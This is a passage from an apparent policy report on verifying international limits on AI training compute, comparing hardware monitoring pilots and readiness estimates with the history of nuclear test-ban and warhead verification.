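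The cost per server also has to be low. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Eight GPUs at $30,000 each cost $240,000, which leaves $2,400 to $24,000 per server for the module, the network cards, the installation and a share of the cost of guards. A pilot can establish what the parts cost in small numbers, but it gives little indication of what a factory would charge for 100,000.

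False alarms are harder to study with so few machines. If each server issued one receipt an hour, two servers would issue about 26,000 in 18 months. Even if none of those receipts raised a false alarm, engineers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 8,800. A cluster of 12,500 servers would issue 300,000 receipts a day, so at that rate it could raise about 34 false alarms daily, more than inspectors could investigate.

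Some problems appear only when many chips work together. During training, thousands of servers exchange data continuously, so a network traffic limit that distinguishes inference from training on two servers would be useless in a cluster that is allowed to train. The verifier would have to decide whether heavy traffic belonged to the declared run or to another. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data centre would need far fewer devices, but it would not monitor traffic between the servers inside.

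Neither pilot has yet shown how to check a large training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang hope to do this with zero-knowledge proofs. Participants at the AViD workshop treated evidence about training as a topic for future research, and found confidential computing generally unsuitable for large-scale training.

Small systems might still be useful early in an agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), written by a non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Verification equipment would then allow them to reopen, and the parties could begin with groups of a few hundred GPUs that only answer users' questions. To test equipment for that use, the next pilot would need hundreds of GPUs and several months of ordinary customer traffic,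 which is a much smaller step than going from 16 GPUs to a frontier cluster.

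## Arms-control inspection technology and how long it waited for treaties

Nuclear arms control provides the best record of how long working equipment takes to get into a treaty, which even a successful pilot on hundreds of GPUs would not show. People building AI checks already draw on that record. Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as two models for its field. Vela was an American research programme that began in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Both worked technically, but Vela's main results came too late for the treaty that prompted it, and the joint experiment took place 14 years after the two governments had signed the treaty it served.

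### Underground tests and the bargain of 1963

In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests led to calls for a ban on nuclear testing, and governments wanted to know whether they could detect a secret test. Experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study the question, as Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Detecting tests in the air or the sea posed little difficulty, because sound waves and radioactive debris travel far, but only seismic waves escape a well-contained underground test. According to Physics Today, the experts had to extrapolate from a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

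Earthquakes produce seismic waves too. To tell them from explosions, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it first drop at some of them. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations, two American physicists calculated that it would take 650, and the conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170. That network was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest.

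Confidence in this plan fell within months. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that, according to new tests in Nevada, the network would identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons. A physicist at RAND then argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. The pessimistic estimates of 1959 relied largely on two explosions with usable data, and judging AI monitoring from tests on one or two chips could be similarly misleading.

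The American government responded by funding research. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner recommended about $18 million a year, about 26 times as much, and the government spent that amount. Project Vela set up around 125 standardised stations, most of them outside the United States. By 1962, its data suggested that only 10 to 15 events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would go unidentified each year.

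Meanwhile, the governments disagreed about how many of these events inspectors could visit. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was again offering three, according to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks*. The difference mattered because, if inspectors had chosen at random among 10 to 15 suspicious events, seven visits would have covered 47% to 70% of them, and three visits 20% to 30%. But Daley stresses that both governments based their numbers on political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not on seismology. The Soviet side also saw every visit as an opportunity for espionage.

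The impasse ended because the politics changed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both sides more willing to compromise, and rising fallout had increased support for a ban on atmospheric tests. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests, which had caused the verification problem. Negotiators began work in Moscow on 15 July and had a text ten days later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force in October 1963. Its five short articles don't mention verification, because each side could monitor the banned tests from afar.

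Fallout dropped, but over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Those explosions gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. The first-movement method proved unreliable because background noise often hides the start of the signal. A better method compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion does. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, so inadequate seismology can't explain most of the delay.

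### Twenty years of rehearsals

Sweden kept the technical work going while the superpowers disagreed. After a meeting of experts in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would lead nowhere and that scientists needed a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international system for exchanging seismic data (Conference on Disarmament, 1991; Console, 2025, a member's account).

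The group divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely report a few numbers about each signal, such as arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only if another country asked for it. The seismologists chose this arrangement because they had little bandwidth. In the 1970s they sent their bulletins by telex over the world's weather-reporting network. Cankaya's design for data centres has a similar division between hashes and the data behind them.

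They tested the system in progressively larger trials. In 1984, participants exchanged mainly the short reports. In 1991, they added full recordings and used data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. The third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype of the single international centre that a treaty would need. More than 50 countries took part, and by February 2000 the centre had catalogued 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. AI verification lacks this kind of operating record, which a verifier would need to set a false alarm rate.

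Formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban started in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and produced a text in September 1996. The expert group held its last meeting in August 1996. The treaty's organisation in Vienna took over the prototype's software, and many of the group's members went to work for it or sat on its committees. Early research clearly gave the negotiators something to use. Scientists could run small trials on modest budgets for years, but the largest rehearsal, at full scale, started only when a treaty was in sight, a year after negotiations began.

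Thirty years after its adoption, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has still not entered into force (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several have refused. Its network of some 300 sensor stations works anyway, because a country can host a seismometer without a treaty. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and each one would then need approval from 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

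### A treaty that waited for its measurements

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. According to the Arms Control Association, they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years later. Much of the dispute in between was about how to measure a test's yield.

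A seismic station records an explosion's magnitude, and analysts convert that to a yield with a formula that depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the American test site in Nevada and the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would read that magnitude as roughly 470 kilotons, three times the limit. A compliant test could therefore look like a gross violation until someone calibrated the measurement at the Soviet site. Power readings from AI chips have the same weakness, since the energy per operation changes with the number format and the data.

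Calibration required access to the other side's test site, which depended on better relations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment to the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The United States still preferred Corrtex, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported a December 1987 compromise that let each side use either method on one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site.

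Weapons laboratories that had spent decades measuring their own explosions needed only eight months to prepare the experiment's first joint measurement. The Federation of American Scientists dates the agreement on the experiment to 9 December 1987, the Nevada test to 17 August 1988 and the Kazakhstan test to 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, comparing the methods allowed the two governments to agree on a verification protocol and so to ratify the treaty in 1990.

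This case is the best evidence that a joint trial can clear the way for a treaty, but the treaty achieved little. Its limit still permitted explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Bush administration said when it sent the treaty and a companion agreement to the Senate that an undefined period of implementation would have to pass before any further limits on testing. More accurate measurement had removed one objection to a comprehensive ban, but the administration still did not want one.

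### Warheads and the yes-or-no light

Monitors can measure an explosion without examining the device that caused it. Warhead inspection is more like AI verification, because inspectors must confirm something about an object whose design the owner must keep secret.

Simple inspection tools have worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, used radiation detectors to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the owner opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape or other details.

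Proving that an object is a warhead, or that a sealed container holds material from one, requires more information, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The usual solution since the 1990s has been an information barrier. A detector takes the full measurement inside a closed box, and a computer in the same box compares it with criteria the parties have agreed, for example that the object contains more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Alternatively, the computer compares the measurement with a stored one from a warhead both sides accept as genuine. In both cases, the box displays only a green or red light and erases the data.

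In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to develop such methods for material removed from weapons. American scientists demonstrated a detector with an information barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. The initiative had produced technical methods and a model legal agreement by the time it ended in 2002, but neither country has put weapon material under that agreement. Relations between the two governments were changing, and no treaty in force required either to open its warhead stores.

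The United Kingdom and Norway took up the work in 2007. Norway has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain had a legal duty as well as a military reason not to reveal a weapon design. In 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon in Norway, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power. They also jointly built information barriers from fairly simple parts. Later exercises, including one in Britain in 2017, involved more countries. All of these partners were friendly, and none was trying to hide a function in the equipment from the others.

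Neither these projects nor any since have produced a method that rivals accept for proving that such a box can be trusted. The inspector has to know that the light reflects a real measurement, and the owner has to know that the box reveals nothing else. Whoever last has the box in private could alter it. The owner will insist on being last, because the box is about to measure something secret, and won't let the inspector take it home afterwards, because it might still hold data.

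Building several identical boxes makes tampering easier to catch. If the parties build ten, the inspector can choose one for the measurement and take the others away to dismantle. If the owner has altered only one box, there is only a 10% chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement. But if someone planted the same flaw in all ten, the inspector must be able to recognise it, and changes to a chip's impurities may be invisible even under a microscope.

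Ordinary testing doesn't rule out a hidden function either, because it shows only that the box works on the inputs tried. If a hidden function responds to only one 64-bit number, checking every possible number at a billion trials a second would take about 585 years. Designers have therefore turned to parts simple enough to understand completely. Researchers at Princeton University built a detector around a 1970s processor with some 3,500 transistors, partly because nobody making chips then would have had a reason to sabotage arms-control equipment. An H100 has about 23 million times as many.

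The problem may still be solvable, since the research programmes were small and no negotiation ever gave them a deadline. A government that badly wanted a warhead treaty might have accepted an inspection device that left some doubt, as governments eventually did with seismology. But three decades of intermittent work by nuclear laboratories didn't produce trusted electronics that were ready for negotiators to use.

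### Long waits and short openings

| Technology | Start of research | First joint trial | First treaty use | What changed in politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tests in the air, at sea and in space | By 1958 | None before the treaty | October 1963 | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis |
| Detecting underground tests with a seismic network | 1959 in Project Vela; 1976 in the expert group | 1984 | Text adopted in September 1996, still not in force | The Cold War ended |
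| Measuring yields at the other side's test site | By 1987, for a treaty signed in 1974 | August 1988 | December 1990 | Gorbachev came to power in 1985 |
| Inspecting warheads through an information barrier | By the mid-1990s | Demonstration to Russian officials in 2000; British–Norwegian exercise in 2009 | None | US–Russian cooperation faded, and no treaty covered stored warheads |

The time from research to treaty use varies too much for an average to be meaningful, but the time available once politics allowed a deal varies less. Negotiators had ten days in 1963, 32 months for the comprehensive ban, and 39 months from the first announcement of joint yield experiments in September 1987 to the threshold treaty's entry into force. None of those periods would have been long enough to develop seismology or a new kind of trusted chip from scratch. Negotiators used the technology that was ready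 and, if they had to, left out of the treaty whatever they could not yet verify.

Scher similarly concludes that, for AI, research that more money cannot speed up has to start before the danger is acute. That seems right for security testing and long trials on working clusters. But finishing the research would not necessarily bring a treaty closer. Seismic monitoring had been good enough for about 25 years when governments resumed serious talks on the comprehensive test ban.

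### What Baker found in the nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply this history to AI. Baker, who later led the six-layer study of AI verification, reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US treaties with Moscow that limited missiles and bombers, and test bans. In each of these three groups, the strongest verification system that came into wide use had no known major failure.

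The IAEA's older safeguards were weaker, and they failed to detect weapons work at secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Inspectors checked nuclear material at sites the state had declared, and no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from such a site. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The states that cheated avoided the sites where checks were strongest, and Baker and colleagues predict that cheaters would likewise use undeclared AI clusters rather than declared ones.

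The negotiators of the 1970s had considered secret sites, but many assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report them, and that few countries could build a whole nuclear fuel cycle in secret. Several designs for AI verification also rely on intelligence agencies to find undeclared clusters. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location. But each state had to ratify it separately, and many still have not. Changes the agency could make by majority vote, such as new instruments, spread much faster. An AI agreement should therefore let its inspectors upgrade their equipment without each state having to ratify the change.

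Baker mainly answers the objections that states would raise to inspections of AI chips by citing nuclear cases where states accepted something comparable. For states worried about revealing the locations of data centres, the precedent is that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. The two countries also accepted foreign monitors outside missile plants, three in total, where teams of 30 lived nearby and watched the fence and the exits without going inside. This is the closest precedent for the guarded data centre in Cankaya's design, although a trained model would be easier to smuggle out than a missile because it fits on a pocket-sized drive. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

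The encryption problem also has a precedent in arms control. Missiles send measurements back to their makers during test flights, and the United States and the Soviet Union used these to learn about each other's weapons. The 1991 START treaty banned encrypting or otherwise hiding the data, apart from 11 exceptions a year. A similar rule could require data centres to leave the traffic on monitored links readable, or to share the keys in a protected facility. But the traffic in an AI cluster may contain the model itself, whereas a missile test sends out a few hours of engineering data.

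States could also object to the cost. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, which would buy 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a sixth of the 30,000-chip cluster in the example above. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards, provided the rules cover only large installations. Making and running the verification mechanisms would cost extra, and Baker argues only that research could in theory make this affordable.

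Baker's study reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion that depends on two preparations. Engineers have to develop inspection methods that are secure, affordable and protective of secrets, and states have to set up a limited system that they can expand later. Developing those methods is most of what remains unsolved in hardware verification, so the study is better evidence that states would tolerate good AI checks than that such checks are coming. The advice to start small has better support, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in 1972, accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987 and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

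### Why the record looks better than it is

States tend to sign treaties they think they can check, so the treaties available to study are a biased sample. The Limited Test Ban has an excellent compliance record partly because its negotiators left hard-to-detect tests out of the ban. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check a rival often exposes weaknesses the rival would rather hide. Many possible treaties presumably failed for that reason before anyone drafted them, so they don't appear in a table of successes and failures.

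The successful systems have also faced few real tests. Baker reports that the test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. If the detections were independent, a network with a true detection rate of only 61% would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all six. North Korea also announced its tests, so detecting them is weak evidence that the network would catch a state that tries to hide one. The Additional Protocol has faced only one known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme, Iran. Baker and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge inspections", but no member has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well they would work against a government that resisted.

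Governments have signed some arms-control agreements with little verification. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. The 2002 treaty on strategic weapons had no verification provisions of its own, and American intelligence agencies concluded that they couldn't confidently monitor it once an older treaty had expired. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because its large arsenal was expensive to maintain. An AI limit would lack that kind of incentive to comply, because the leading developers are all trying to get more computing power.

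These cases weaken the idea that governments wait for verification technology before agreeing to treaties. When cheating seemed unattractive or unimportant, governments have accepted limits they could barely check. They have also refused limits they could have checked well. Verification probably matters most when both sides want a deal but each fears that the other would gain a lot by cheating. A limit on frontier training between the United States and China would be such a case if both governments wanted one.

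### Daley's warning about better monitors

Daley considers an agreement under which the two countries would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Daley's central claim is that better monitoring can make such an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and the stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and a rival could store the reports to analyse later with better tools.

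In the test-ban debates, opponents of a comprehensive ban used a real technical uncertainty for political ends, treating the possibility of muffling explosions as a fatal flaw. Project Vela planned to test the idea with an explosion in a cavity, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though it had no need to keep the work secret. This suggested that cheating by muffling explosions was much harder than the critics had implied, but the evidence came after the 1963 treaty.

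In the 1988 experiment, by contrast, giving the two countries greater access to each other's test sites settled a years-long dispute and did not lead to demands for more, perhaps because a yield is a single number that reveals little about how a weapon works. Daley's remedy for AI, called filterability, has a similar aim. The monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a state, and the history of information barriers gives little reason to expect it soon.

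Daley also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating before a negotiation, using agreed assumptions and publishing their margins of error. If such teams had existed in 1959, Congress might have been warned that the estimate of 100 to 500 suspicious earthquakes rested on two explosions. The proposal would make it harder for politicians to exaggerate, though it would not stop them.

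### How chips differ from warheads and explosions

Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion without the tester's cooperation, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Satellite images can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips compute. An AI agreement modelled on the Limited Test Ban would therefore cover only what outsiders can observe, such as the number and size of large data centres. It would leave training inside permitted buildings as free as underground testing was after 1963. Such a treaty might be quick to negotiate, but it might also change as little as the test ban did.

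*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical quantities that trained experts can check against an objective standard, while no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting operations is closer to a physical measurement, which is one reason to start with training compute. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over chips, energy and talent. This objection applies more to limiting AI than to verifying a limit. Uranium also has peaceful uses, yet the IAEA can check it by weighing and sampling. An inspector can't weigh a computation, though, and the same chip can switch from permitted to forbidden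 work within minutes.

One response, which Hickey takes from the INF Treaty, is to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents this as a design goal for future AI verification. START similarly required different types of missile to have visible differences. A data centre that only runs models for customers could perhaps do without the fast connections that large training runs need, so an inspector could recognise it from its cabling. Training methods that need less communication would gradually make this distinction less reliable.

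AI also changes faster. A 5-kiloton explosion is as hard to detect today as it would have been in 1958 with the same instruments. But if training efficiency triples every year, as in the first section's example, a capability that now takes 30,000 H100s 96 days to train would take about 124 of them after five years, the time between the Conference of Experts and the Limited Test Ban. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, about 940 chips would be enough, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. The expert group's 20-year schedule would be useless. Daley makes the same objection and asks for short, revisable cycles of testing. Quick detection also matters more for AI, because a state that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model can no longer prevent it.

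Other differences make chips easier to inspect. No nuclear power will let inspectors cut open a warhead, but a state could let them cut open 29 chips out of 30,000 with little loss. The companies that make network cards and servers replace their products every few years, so a good design could spread without a government programme on the scale of Vela. Rival states could also hold joint trials before they trust each other. Seismologists mostly practised on earthquakes, which belonged to no government and revealed no weapon design, and AI verifiers could similarly practise on openly published models, data and code. American and Chinese engineers could each bring their own equipment to a neutral cluster, train a small public model, and see whether they got the same count.

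*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust. Trials on open models would be a good start, but they would test only the instruments. The hardest part of warhead verification was getting an owner to let a rival's electronics near a real secret, and a trial without secrets can't show whether either government would do that.

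## Readiness grades and estimates of the time needed

In past arms talks, negotiators used whatever equipment was ready when a political opening came. Estimates of how long it will take to get hardware checks on AI ready range from about one year to more than eight. They differ partly because some cover the time to a first working system, while others cover the time until most of the world's chips have it.

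### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

The most systematic assessment is Ansari's, from April 2026. It sorts proposals published since 2022 into 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari graded the mechanisms by technology readiness level, a nine-step engineering scale of how close an invention is to routine use.

| Grade | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
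|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches |
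| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Domestic regulators can already do a good deal with billing records, identity checks and the power to cut off a cloud customer. Ansari names six core mechanisms for a treaty among many states. Four still require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches. The other two, physical inspections and chip supply chain controls, are largely available. Ansari therefore concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature.

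The grades are one researcher's reading of published work, made without an expert panel or new tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower grade. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have more advanced work that they haven't published.

Some grades also depend on the adversary, and the lower grade is the relevant one for a treaty. Software that recognises training from a chip's behaviour is "currently deployable" if the cloud customer cooperates, but only "near-term" if the customer tries to disguise the work. Remote attestation drops from near-term to requiring R&D if it has to withstand a state that holds the chips.

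Ansari's assessment of 20 mechanisms doesn't include network taps, so it provides little information about the add-on equipment that could be ready first. It also predates some progress, including the tests of workload classifiers against disguised training.

A second-hand summary of a status report by Amodo lists 17 workstreams, with four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. The four categories add up to 18, so at least one number is wrong or one workstream is counted twice. The numbers are too unreliable to measure progress.

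### A field of a few dozen people

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reached a judgement similar to Ansari's. It considers none of the main verification technologies mature and says most of the promising ones have no working prototype. By its optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo, who writes online as tomsmilton, counts only about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. The count of 15 is compatible with the figure of 50 if most of the 50 do research and few build equipment. tomsmilton also estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical verification for international agreements. £15 million is about 2% of the price of 30,000 H100s.

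Amodo would benefit from more funding, as tomsmilton acknowledges, and a low estimate of past spending helps make the case for it. But IFP, which has no equipment to sell, also describes a very small field. With so few people working on the problems, slow progress so far is weak evidence that they are hard to solve, and equally weak evidence that more money would solve them quickly.

Money could buy hardware immediately. IFP identifies access to hardware as a major bottleneck, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. It thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, possibly more than the field has spent in total so far.

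### What each estimate counts

The longest estimate is for new chip features. Ansari cites a 2024 CNAS report in which Aarne and colleagues expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop them. The features would then take another four years to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari gives as six to eight or more.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report of July 2025, gives a shorter estimate of a few years of serious effort for data-centre equipment and a jointly verified facility. That figure is more credible because the report's assumptions are pessimistic. But if the spending figures above are roughly right, serious effort has hardly started, and the few years should be counted from when it does. The estimate also leaves out AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where, according to the report,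 detailed regulation is likely to face severe political obstacles.

Plan A has the shortest development time. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published it in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms-control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan allows one to two years to develop verification that doesn't depend on trust and assumes it will take about ten years for untrackable computing to become feasible.

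AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by both governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The estimate of one to two years therefore depends on political commitment that neither government has shown. It is a useful guide to what a crash programme might aim for, but poor evidence of when equipment will be ready without one.

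Under Plan A, both countries would also track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. Of today's roughly 20 million frontier chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days if somebody gathered them into one cluster. Even a successful Plan A would need other ways to find large hidden clusters.

Cankaya's target of weeks or months for add-on equipment is a requirement for the design, and it covers only installation after the equipment works.

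| Source | Basis | Adversary | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, cited by Ansari | Think-tank report | Varies with the level of protection | 5.5 to 8 years | Developing chip features and spreading them |
| Oxford report | Analysis with pessimistic assumptions | Rival states | "A few years" of serious effort | Verifying AI in data centres |
| Plan A | Scenario that recommends a policy | The United States and China | 1 to 2 years | Development only |
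| Cankaya | Design requirement | Rival states | Weeks or months | Installation only |

None of these estimates comes from an engineering schedule with tasks, staff and test dates. They also leave out the time a rival would need to examine and accept the equipment.

### From a prototype to a rival's acceptance

Inference verification is the closest to having prototypes. Amodo and Lucid are already running pilots, and *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 explanation of Cankaya's design, describes most of the remaining work as combining existing technologies at a reasonable cost. That seems fair for a first demonstration but is probably too optimistic for the finished system, since the remaining tasks include securing the evaluation cluster and agreeing on what counts as a false alarm.

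Verifying training will take longer. Auditing part of an ordinary training run might require the whole data centre to repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that low-communication training could help. This method divides the chips into groups that work separately and exchange results only occasionally, so an auditor could repeat the work of just one group. The post presents this idea as speculation, and it would work only if the group's calculations gave exactly the same result each time. Verification researchers have mostly seen low-communication training as a threat, because it lets developers spread a run across many sites.

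Once a prototype works, red teams have to test it by attacking it. Lucid's red-team project should end in the first half of 2028 and covers only 16 GPUs. IFP proposes a larger competition in which each team would get a cluster of up to about one megawatt, run real AI workloads and sign mock agreements with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

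One megawatt would power about 670 H100s and their servers, or 84 eight-GPU machines. Running that many machines would also give much better evidence about false alarms. If they produced hourly receipts for 18 months without a false alarm, that would show with 95% confidence that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs should produce fewer than one false alarm a day. The same record from Lucid's two servers would only show that the cluster should produce fewer than about 34 a day.

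A prize competition may still not attract attackers as capable as a state's. tomsmilton thinks development can happen in public but red-teaming needs the skills of a national security agency, and suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute work with the country's cyber-security centre. Britain set a precedent around 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. tomsmilton also wants international joint experiments on AI verification in 2027.

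These trials could overlap. If a test on several hundred GPUs began only after Lucid's project and lasted 18 months, it would end around late 2029. If it began in mid-2027, it would end around the end of 2028. Starting earlier would probably mean replacing some equipment when Lucid's red team found flaws, but that would be a much smaller setback than losing a year.

How long installation takes depends mostly on how many people can do it. At two hours per eight-GPU server, fitting equipment to 20 million chips would take five million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people. A treaty could start with the largest clusters, which would greatly reduce the work.

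| Stage | Equipment added to existing data centres | Features in new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Pilots under way for inference; training is behind | No complete device; 18 months to 4 years of development |
| Red-teamed system | 16-GPU test due to end in the first half of 2028 | Depends on the prototype |
| Installation | Weeks or months, if Cankaya's target is met | Another 4 years |
| Acceptance by a rival | No estimate | No estimate |

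Governments would also have to decide who can accept the equipment on their behalf. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several American agencies have relevant expertise, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for talking with a rival about reducing risks. It describes a similar problem in China, though with a different structure. Spy agencies, regulators and diplomats would probably all want a say before an American data centre could install a Chinese-built tap. They could start settling that question while engineers are still building the tap.

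### How quickly a new chip feature spreads

The four years that CNAS allows for a chip feature to spread may seem too long in a market growing as fast as this one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that growth has been steady, the share of all the computing power ever sold that was sold in the last T months is

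share = 1 − 2^(−T/9)

If every new chip included a feature, half of all computing power sold would have it after nine months. The share would reach 84% after two years, 95% after 39 months and 97.5% after four years. The four-year estimate therefore makes more sense as the time needed to cover nearly all of the world's computing power, since a feature could reach most of it much sooner.

The formula assumes that every manufacturer adds the feature to every chip from the same day. If only 80% of new computing power had it, the share after 39 months would be 76% and could never exceed 80%. The formula also assumes that sales keep growing at the same rate. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months on the day the feature appeared, the share would take about 61 months to reach 95%.

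Computing power sold also differs from computing power in use. Owners retire old chips because they break or use too much electricity, so the share of working chips with the feature would probably be higher than the formula suggests. But a state planning to cheat could keep its old chips running.

The remaining 5% would matter a great deal. If every chip made from today on had the feature, the 5% without it after 39 months would be all of the roughly 20 million chips that exist now. The example run in the first section uses 30,000 H100s, which is only 0.15% of that number.

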